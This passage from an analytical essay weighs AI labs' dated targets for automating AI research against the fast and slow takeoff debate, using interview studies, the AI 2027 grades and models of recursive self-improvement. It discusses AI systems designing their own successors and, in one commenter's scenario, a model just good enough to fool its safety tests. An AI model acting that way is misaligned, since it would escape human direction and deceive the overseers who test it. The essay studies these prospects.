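He was more specific on a podcast, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how precisely somebody has to specify the task. You might give an intern a particular idea for improving the models, or ask it to run an evaluation differently. He didn't expect to have a system in 2026 that you could simply tell to improve model capability.

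In October 2025, Pachocki described the intern as something that would meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers. By September 2026, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the target had been met, the intern was described as something that could do well-defined tasks under human direction. The change matters for the takeoff dispute because a system might handle three-day tasks perfectly well and still not speed up the lab much, for instance if people need two days to check the results or if experiments have to wait for free chips.

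The 2028 target has also changed. In October 2025 Pachocki described the researcher as "fully automated". In March 2026 the target was a group of AI agents that would tackle complex problems independently in mathematics, physics and other fields. In September OpenAI described a researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, while Fortune (2026) described the same target as a system that could set its own research questions. These descriptions don't quite contradict each other, since many human scientists choose their own questions and still have a supervisor. But they leave OpenAI a lot of room to decide in March 2028 whether what it has built meets the target.

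### Anthropic, Jack Clark and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, often gets credit for predicting that AI research could be fully automated as early as 2027. The claim comes from a sentence in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of the company's safety goals. Anthropic considers it plausible that, "as soon as early 2027", its systems could do all the work of large teams of leading scientists, or at least "dramatically accelerate" it. Anthropic used the same phrase about automating teams in its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, to mark an especially risky level of ability (Business Today, 2026). The roadmap still contained the sentence in October.

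Anthropic's claim is much weaker than the popular version. Dramatic acceleration would be enough to meet it, without full automation, and AI is one of four example fields, alongside energy, robotics and weapons development. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic uses its date to say when most of its safety measures should be ready. A deadline for precautions should be the earliest date at which they might be needed, even if a later one is more likely, so early 2027 is neither a target nor a central forecast.

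Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, gives no specific date. Its timeline of AI development at the company ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?", in which Claude continuously improves future versions of Claude. That would amount to full recursive self-improvement, which the essay calls "not inevitable" but says could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

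The essay describes three scenarios. In the first, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely, the trend stalls because research judgment can't be scaled up or because chips or electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic says this is probably where AI development is heading. In the third, AI systems design their own successors. The obstacle to that is research taste, meaning skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it.

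Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote that essay with Marina Favaro, but he had made a bolder forecast under his own name a month earlier. In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, he gives a probability of about 60% that AI research and development will need no human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% by the end of 2027. He defines this milestone as a frontier model that can autonomously train its own successor. He thinks a smaller model, well behind the frontier, might do this within a year or two.

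Clark bases his forecast on the idea that most AI research is unglamorous. Researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at many of those steps. He doesn't expect the milestone in 2027 because he doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. That seems too strong, given that his own forecast leaves a 40% chance that it won't happen by then. A shortage of chips, or a lab's decision to slow down, could delay the milestone by a year without any deficiency in the approach.

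Google DeepMind does not appear to have set a public date. Clark calls it the most circumspect of the big three and quotes its position that the automation of alignment research "should be done when feasible".

| Source and date of statement | Milestone | Date given | Stated confidence | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment solved with the help of an automated alignment researcher | July 2027 | "Not guaranteed to succeed" | Convincing the machine learning and safety community |
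| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | "Plausible" | At first, speeding up researchers. Later, doing well-defined tasks of up to a few days. |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "Plausible" | Delivering larger research projects autonomously, with no stated test |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI that automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | As soon as early 2027 | "Plausible" | No test, because the date is for planning precautions |
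| Clark, May 2026 | AI research and development without humans | End of 2028 | About 60% (30% by the end of 2027) | A frontier model can autonomously train its successor |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | "20XX?" | "Not inevitable" | AI designs and develops its own successor |
| Google DeepMind | Automated alignment research | None | None | None |

### What a company's target is evidence of

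A target is good evidence of what a company is trying to do. OpenAI reorganised its research around the automated researcher, and Altman and Pachocki listed it among the company's three main aims in a 2026 note reported by TechRadar. Publishing a date also puts pressure on the people who have to meet it. Anthropic says it publishes dated goals as a "forcing function" to get its departments to work together. But it moved one security deadline from May to September 2026 after deciding that other work was more urgent, and it finished another goal months early. OpenAI announced its 2023 alignment team just as firmly as its automated researcher, so that team is the obvious warning against treating a target as a guarantee.

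Unlike a weather forecast, a lab's target can affect the outcome it predicts, because the lab spends money and computing power trying to meet it. The lab also usually judges the result itself. Success shows what a determined effort could achieve, but tells us less about how well anyone understood the pace of progress beforehand.

It is harder to say whether the dates also reflect inside knowledge. In the livestream, Altman said that OpenAI had many separate research results it hadn't yet combined, and that it could predict fairly well how they would work together. He and Pachocki both denied having an enormously better model in reserve. Knowledge of that kind might help OpenAI predict a year ahead, which is far enough for the intern target, but hardly as far as March 2028, more than two years away. Clark, who works inside a leading lab, says his estimate rests mainly on public information,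 so it deserves weight more for its argument than for his position.

Labs also have commercial reasons to announce such goals. OpenAI published its dates on the same day it announced a new corporate structure that would help it raise capital. It had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure, and Altman said it would eventually need revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year and that going public was its most likely path. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic published its June essay while preparing to go public. Clark mentions a startup called Recursive Superintelligence that had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. OpenAI also used its 2023 announcement to recruit staff, ending it with an appeal to machine learning experts to switch to alignment.

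According to The Information, many researchers believe that the first lab to reach recursive self-improvement will be very hard to catch. This is close to what Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2008 about a single project leaving its rivals behind. People who believe it will want to work for the likely winner and own shares in it. So a lab can have a business reason to sound like the fast-takeoff camp, whatever its researchers think.

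The commercial motive doesn't make the dates false, since a company that really expected to automate research would also want the money and have the same reasons to announce its plans. But it does mean that the announcement alone should change an outsider's view only a little. OpenAI's caveats deserve slightly more weight, because a company that only wanted to impress investors wouldn't volunteer that it had missed its goals miserably.

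### Why a target can't show that takeoff will be fast

Even if the dates are honest and well informed, they concern when AI will be able to do research, while the two camps disagree about how abruptly things will change around that point. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected automated research, so whichever of them is right, a lab would at some stage see it coming and announce a date, and we can't use the announcement to decide between them.

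An early date doesn't settle whether takeoff will be fast either. If the automated researcher arrives in March 2028 and superintelligence takes another five years, takeoff will have been slow despite its early start. Anthropic's essay allows for delays even after full recursive self-improvement. Progress would then depend on how much computing power the AI had, and self-improvement alone would not immediately change industry or markets. For example, a trial of a drug's effects over decades would still take that long.

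The 18-month gap between OpenAI's two dates is more informative about takeoff than either date alone. Pachocki and Altman didn't explain how they chose the dates, but Pachocki's five-hour figure allows a rough check. If "a few days" means three working days, or 24 hours, going from five hours in October 2025 to 24 in September 2026 takes a little over two doublings, or one about every four and a half months. According to Anthropic's essay, which uses data from the evaluation group METR, the length of task AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, up from a previous pace of every seven months. The two measures aren't the same, since a programming contest is much tidier than research. Still, the intern target looks like a continuation of the existing trend, without a jump.

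The same arithmetic extends to March 2028. If the length doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months, and three days of work becomes 68 working days, or roughly three months. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold, to three and a half weeks. Three months is reasonable for a larger research project, but three and a half weeks is rather short, so meeting the March 2028 target seems to require the faster trend to continue.

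Pachocki says a full researcher also has to cope with much vaguer instructions, an ability that METR's trend doesn't measure. METR's figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and someone else has already chosen the task. A model might learn to handle vaguer instructions by working on longer tasks, or research taste might turn out to be a separate problem that takes much longer to solve.

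If the intern itself doubled the pace of OpenAI's research from the day it arrived, the next 18 months would contain three years of work at the old speed, and if it made research ten times faster, they would contain 15 years of work. The 18-month gap therefore implies that OpenAI expected only a modest speedup from the intern or thought a great deal of work remained. Neither suggests that the intern would rebuild itself into something far better within weeks.

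OpenAI's schedule looks like the long approach Christiano described, with a weaker system at work for a year and a half before the stronger one. If the schedule had put the full researcher only a month or two after the intern, that would have been some evidence for the kind of threshold Yudkowsky described. But the schedule ends in March 2028 and doesn't cover what an AI does once it can redesign itself, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's sharpest predictions.

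## How each camp read the targets, October 2025 to August 2026

OpenAI's schedule did not address what the two camps dispute, so people could fit it to what they already believed. Some thought the labs were openly aiming at the event that fast-takeoff theorists consider the trigger. Others saw in it the gradual approach that Christiano had described, and a third group doubted that a company's goal supported either view.

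Among the longtime participants in the dispute, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, do not appear to have written about the dates in these months. Habryka touched on the subject in a LessWrong thread in the spring of 2026, while arguing about alignment research rather than OpenAI's schedule. He thought a lab could probably reach recursive self-improvement by training AI on tasks whose solutions are easy to check. Most of those who did comment on the dates were bloggers and newsletter writers, and they don't speak for any of these four.

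### What researchers expected before the dates

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so the answers can't be a reaction to the October livestream. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

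The people Field and colleagues interviewed were judging how dangerous automated AI research would be, not how abrupt a takeoff it would cause. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that institutions would fail to keep up. Both worries make sense even if takeoff lasts several years. The sample also leans towards people interested in the subject, because Field and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.

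Seventeen interviewees described much the same path. AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project while people set the direction, and eventually run whole research cycles alone. OpenAI's intern belongs somewhere in the middle of that path and its automated researcher near the end, so the October targets added dates to a progression many researchers already expected.

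In a follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counted 12 of 21 interviewees who expected continued scaling to produce AI that matches human researchers. Those at the leading labs mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Lab researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident predictions of a stall turn out false. One PhD student said that an academic who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some people at the labs said that believers tend to leave academia to work there, and more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs have investors to impress. Each group has a reason to be biased, so the split is weak evidence about who is right.

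Many of those who doubted that recursive self-improvement was near shared a premise with Yudkowsky. According to Field, their most common reason was a belief that general intelligence needs a discontinuous breakthrough, perhaps in memory or creativity. Yudkowsky also thought in 2021 that the most important leap was still to come. The people most confident that AI would soon automate its own research argued rather like Christiano, mostly citing smooth trends such as METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete.

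Even inside the labs, people imagined different kinds of takeoff. One research scientist described a "bootstrapping level", the point at which a model can judge its own answers well enough that human time no longer limits progress. Another complained that people treat self-improvement as all or nothing, and said it seemed "much more gradual" to him. Sixteen of the 25 expressed some doubt about explosive growth, but only two dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether.

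### Labs that aim at the trigger

*The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, by the pseudonymous blogger prinz (2026), made the most careful case for the fast reading after October. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that takeoff had started, prinz thought he meant that OpenAI had begun a deliberate programme to automate AI research. Most people took Altman to mean that AI was improving quickly. The first step in the programme, prinz argued, was Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier and that shares its name with the company's 2021 model.

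The evidence is circumstantial. In April 2025 OpenAI added recursive self-improvement to the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is too risky. If the programme began in March 2025, the automated researcher is due three years later and the intern is due halfway through. That would account for the 18-month gap between the targets, which OpenAI never explained. It would also make the gap less informative about how much OpenAI expects the intern to speed up the remaining work, because the company may simply have split a three-year plan in half.

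But the starting date is a guess. The same essay quotes Pachocki saying in September 2025 that the automated researcher had been OpenAI's goal "for a couple years now", which suggests an earlier start. It also quotes Lukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher, who described the intern modestly. He imagined giving Codex a fairly clear idea and asking it to write code that runs fast on eight machines or a hundred. That would be very useful to a researcher, but far less capable than Good's machine that designs better machines.

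One remark in the essay fits the fast-takeoff camp's picture of a single project pulling ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected labs to hold back some abilities as models improved at machine learning research, because a lab wouldn't want to give competitors a model that can design a much better architecture. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer also expected labs to keep such models to themselves. If they do, outsiders will see less of the progress, and it may look more sudden to them than to the lab.

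In February 2026 the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* went further. It said that Anthropic and OpenAI had been "explicit about their intention to create an intelligence explosion", and that the explosion had already begun because AI was meaningfully accelerating its own development. That conclusion doesn't follow. If AI makes research 30% faster and the speedup stays at 30%, AI is accelerating its own development without causing an intelligence explosion.

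Shakeel Hashim made a more guarded case in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, published in March 2026. He cited OpenAI's dates and a remark by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already happening. Hashim called fully automated AI research the tipping point and linked it to Good's intelligence explosion. He asked readers to imagine breakthroughs as big as OpenAI's o1 coming every few weeks instead of every few months, and then every few days. He warned that once takeoff started, there would be "no time left to think".

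Hashim's imagined sequence is close to Christiano's, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. It ends very fast, but a stage of months and a stage of weeks come before the stage of days, and people could notice both earlier stages. Hashim also listed reasons for doubt. OpenAI's best model could solve only 8% of the tasks on a test built from real research and engineering problems at the company. Cotra, who had since joined METR, put the chance of full automation by the end of 2026 at 10%. Hashim acknowledged that experts disagree about how much even full automation would speed up research, since a shortage of computing power might hold it back.

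Some of the confusion comes from the word "takeoff". In his May 2026 essay, Clark set out to explain why "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". He meant the approach to automated research, while Yudkowsky and Christiano were mainly arguing about what comes after it. Clark wrote that the future after full automation would be nearly impossible to forecast. That is compatible with a sudden takeoff, but he didn't predict one. In June he told Axios that AI progress would speed up in the coming years (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026), which both camps would accept.

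### An intern first, then a researcher

On the continuous reading, OpenAI's two dates mark steps on a gradual path, with people directing first the intern and then the researcher. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, came closest to this view in his February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, though he didn't mention Christiano or the old dispute. He thought the automation of AI research was unlikely to happen in "one recognizably discrete event" and was, in an important sense, already under way.

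Ball assumed that some form of automated research was coming soon, and asked what it would change. He described two scenarios and said we don't know which one we are in. In the first, AI research speeds up a great deal, but pundits still complain that nothing has happened. He compared this to a Bugatti passing a bystander at 200 miles per hour, followed a few minutes later by another at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone inside, but the bystander may not notice it. In the second scenario, the car works out by itself how to fly, and the people at the wheel can explain what it did but didn't design it.

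For the first scenario, Ball started from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better algorithms, training data and software let a lab get about four times as much out of the same computing power each year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would raise that to 40 times. Ball thought this unlikely, because human researchers may already be finding most of the practical gains. Automated researchers might only double the yearly gain to eightfold, or raise it by a fifth, to 4.8-fold.

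Ball's arithmetic understates the effect because gains like these compound. A lab that did two years of work in one would improve its efficiency 16-fold (4 × 4), and one that worked a fifth faster would improve it about 5.3-fold. A lab that did ten years of work in one would improve it about a million-fold, unless it ran out of gains to find. The corrected range is much wider than his, so the outcome depends even more on how soon the easy discoveries run out.

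Ball also expected other limits to matter. Models often failed to come up with interesting hypotheses. As long as chips are scarce, people inside a lab will also argue over who gets to use them, and he thought this much harder to automate than coding. But he overstated OpenAI's target, writing that the company envisioned hundreds of thousands of automated interns, when Altman had said the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

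Ball's claim that most people can't tell very fast progress from extremely fast progress is a problem for Christiano, who expected people to feel that everything was going crazy before superintelligence arrived. If Ball is right, the public could largely miss a gradual takeoff. The calm that fast-takeoff thinkers expect beforehand would then be a poor way to tell a fast takeoff from a gradual one.

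In the spring of 2026, a LessWrong writer reviewed Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list but concluded that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. The reviewer argued that labs were already using AI heavily in AI research and that the sharp gain in ability Yudkowsky warned about hadn't come.

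One commenter wasn't surprised, because humans were still in the loop and models couldn't yet judge their own work over long periods. Habryka had said essentially the same thing in 2024. Another suggested that the danger could stay near zero while ability rose steadily, until some ordinary upgrade produced a model just good enough to fool its tests. That is a serious point, but it no longer includes the idea that ability will jump, only the idea that there may be no warning.

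In the same thread, someone passed on a recent remark by Christiano that he now thought slow takeoff, by his own output-doubling test, was only 40% likely, down from about two-thirds in 2018. He had said that losing the Olympiad bet would make him think a hard takeoff more likely, which may explain some of the change. The report is second-hand and doesn't include his reasons, so nothing connects the change to OpenAI's targets. If the report is accurate, onlookers were telling the best-known defender of slow takeoff that he had won when he had come to expect a fast one by his own definition.

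### Doubts about both readings

In May 2026, Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputed an assumption that the fast reading depends on, that superintelligence in every field would soon follow the automation of AI research. Reed accepted that AI systems were starting to build themselves, and he called the inference natural and almost the default story of AI progress, but he argued that automating research isn't sufficient. His title alludes to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An automated lab could have this problem, since it can most easily improve the abilities it can score, and may leave the others behind.

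Reed's objection doesn't depend on whether OpenAI meets its dates. Other doubters thought the dates were optimistic. Cotra, for instance, wrote that fully automating AI research "still seems like a tall order".

In July 2026, employees of the leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Field put the number of signatures at 1,224. The statement, reprinted in Clark's newsletter, says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", but that it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate progress. The employees thus separated the claim that automation could be close from any claim about how much it would speed up progress, and were confident only about the first.

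### Grading *AI 2027*

Another way to judge the fast-takeoff camp is to check a forecast with its own dates. In April 2025, six months before OpenAI's livestream, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain might use AI to speed up its research until it reached superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

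| Date in the scenario | System | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but does badly at even simple long tasks | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers, with the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task as well as the best engineer, much faster and more cheaply, but still lacks research taste | 4x |

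A speed of 1.5x means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it, including time spent waiting for experiments. The forecasters attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. The speed applies only to algorithms, so 4x would make AI progress as a whole about 2.5 times as fast. Reaching 4x takes 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, because coding is only one of the limits on research.

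In the scenario, AIs surpass all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought AI progress toward that level could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

The scenario in *AI 2027* counts as fast because takeoff lasts only about a year, but ability still rises gradually. Each agent is somewhat better than the one before and speeds up research somewhat more, much as in Christiano's account. OpenAI's schedule is slower, allowing 18 months just to get from an automated intern to an automated researcher. *AI 2027* goes from Agent-2 to superintelligence in less time than that.

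The forecasters graded their own predictions in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on the numerical predictions had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, and they thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that included it estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

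The individual scores varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. They had also given OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but later put the real lead among American companies at two months at most. That error matters for takeoff because a project with a short lead is less likely to leave its rivals behind.

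The prediction most relevant to recursive self-improvement, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17%. One of the forecasters explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. They did so because a METR trial, published after the scenario, found that early-2025 coding tools made open-source developers slower. The group judged that the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh. That is reasonable for the rate of improvement, but the scenario also predicted the size of the speedup, which was behind schedule.

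In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that real progress was moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. This grade isn't directly comparable to the one from February, and doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up, because the group had changed what it counted. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified that had missed badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

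The speedup of research was still well below what the scenario predicted. The scenario's largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey the group chose to measure it. The group saw no sign that the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026. It also didn't think Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then. But it thought the scenario was about right on how far Chinese models trail American ones, with a gap of around seven months against a predicted six. It called the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very much on point.

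These grades show that a group of fast-takeoff forecasters predicted the direction of AI progress well but somewhat overestimated its speed. They don't yet show that takeoff will be fast, because everything graded so far comes from the period before takeoff, when Christiano also expected better coding tools and rising revenue. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a June 2026 assessment of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 fast-takeoff forecast, doesn't yet show it either. It marks his prediction that AI will do an AI researcher's job by 2027 as open, and the intelligence explosion he expected between 2027 and 2029 as pending.

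The disputed part of *AI 2027* begins after AI has taken over coding. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, a leading lab would reach Automated Coder in mid-2027. This is the point at which the lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. At 60% of the pace, the lab would reach it in early 2028, just before OpenAI's automated researcher is due.

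## Whether an automated researcher leads to a fast takeoff: the models

If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target in the strongest sense, AI will take over all the work of building better AI. The pace of progress would then depend on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which speeds progress up, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or if the process runs short of something other than intelligence.

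Yudkowsky asked much the same question in 2013, when he wrote about returns on cognitive reinvestment. Economists and forecasters have since put it into equations.

### The feedback loop

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a lab can get out of a fixed set of chips. If S doubles, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. In the simplest models, S = R^r, where r is the returns to research, the number of times S doubles for each doubling of R. Doubling R multiplies S by 4 if r = 2, but by only about 1.4 if r = 0.5.

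Once AI does all the research, it supplies new effort in proportion to S. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If r = 2, the multiplier is 0.71, so the next doublings take 2.8 months, 2 months and 1.4 months. Infinitely many doublings would take less than 14 months in total (4 ÷ 0.29). If r = 1, the larger workforce exactly makes up for the harder problems, and every doubling takes four months. If r = 0.5, the first three doublings take 4, 8 and 16 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing all the research.

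| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings (months) | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | 25 months |
| 1 | The same time | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | 18 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 341 years |

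The loop runs away whenever r is above 1, but this can happen gradually. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement still takes about two years. However large r is, each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before, so a takeoff lasting weeks from start to finish would also need a first doubling much shorter than four months. Later doublings can still be fast, and at r = 2 the tenth takes about five days.

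The value of r also affects how far one project gets ahead of the others. If a rival starts the same process three months after the leader, the leader's software stays about 1.7 times as good as the rival's at r = 1. At r = 2, it is about 30 times as good by the leader's thirteenth month.

The formula leaves out the years before full automation, when people still do part of the work. It includes no delay between discovering better software and using it, although in practice a lab has to train a new model first. It also leaves out the chips that experiments need and the effort wasted when many researchers duplicate each other's work. It keeps r constant, puts no ceiling on S, and includes the number of AI researchers but not their quality.

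Because S is assumed to rise smoothly, no value of r can produce the sudden threshold Yudkowsky described. A high r would support the fast-takeoff camp's view of how long takeoff lasts, but it wouldn't settle whether progress is continuous.

### Estimates of r

Forethought, a research group, has published much of the work on this question. Its paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* illustrates an r above 1 with the history of human population. More people came up with more ideas about farming, which led to more food and so to more people. The population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million in the year 0, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has since slowed, mainly because people have fewer children. So a feedback loop can accelerate for centuries and then weaken for a reason unrelated to ideas.

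The obvious way to estimate r for AI is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected the available figures, which vary. Some researchers estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year in the main training stage, while another estimate, for the whole process, is that it falls to a tenth. Staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

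If effort and software efficiency both triple each year, r is 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, r is 2.1 (log 10 ÷ log 3). If it grows only 2.5-fold, another published estimate for frontier models, r is 0.8. So uncertainty about this one input is enough to change whether the models predict that progress will speed up or slow down. Outsiders can do little to reduce that uncertainty, because they have only rough estimates of the computing power behind models since 2024 and no data on how much of it labs use to run AI researchers.

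In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after AI took over research. If r were 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before.

Using a single r also means assuming that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip supports on those tasks.

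Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for a runaway. If only efficiency improves, the lab gets a vast AI workforce that has to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli used METR's time horizon to estimate how fast capability is growing, and got a return of 3.45, well above the required 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency was 1.07, only just above 1, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. It happened in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. A shortage of chips could only make an explosion less likely,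 so leaving them out makes the 49% too high.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculated that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

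On those figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, though they think it is getting stronger. That is compatible with Forethought's median of 1.2 for r, because the 9% comes from labs where people still do much of the work, while r describes what would happen once AI does all of it.

### The compute bottleneck

Automated researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for work that AI can speed up and two for experiments that it can't. If AI does the eight days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take two days, so AI can make it at most five times as fast.

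Experiments use most of a lab's research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and that the final training of its models took the other 10%. A lab also can't get more chips quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a lab can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Higher revenue also buys more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that feedback loop to be slower.

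The role of chips also makes the historical record a poor guide to r. Greenblatt (2026), in *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up*, estimates that labs' computing power has grown about fourfold a year and their staff about threefold. He thinks the extra staff helped only about as much as making existing staff 1.3 times as fast, because new people need training, good ones become harder to find, and large teams are hard to run in parallel. If he is right, most recent software progress came from running more experiments, and nobody has yet seen what a huge increase in research labour does when the number of chips stays the same.

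A thought experiment in AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that the bottleneck is less severe than the ten-day example implies. It describes SlowCorp, which has the same total amount of computing to use as a normal lab, but only a week to use it instead of a year, and a fifth of the staff, who are also less able. AI Futures Project guesses that the normal lab would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. A fully automated lab, with 50 times as much working time as the normal lab, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers, should have a similar advantage over the normal lab.

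The two comparisons aren't quite symmetrical, because labs try to hire about as many researchers as their chips can support. Losing most of them would probably hurt more than gaining 50 times as many would help. But the essay is right that the experiments in the ten-day example don't always have to take two days. A lab with plenty of researchers and few chips could design smaller experiments and check them more carefully before running them. Economists have tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in experiments, but their results so far are inconclusive.

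Small experiments can also be misleading. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI researcher with a small experiment budget might test such an idea, see little benefit and drop it.

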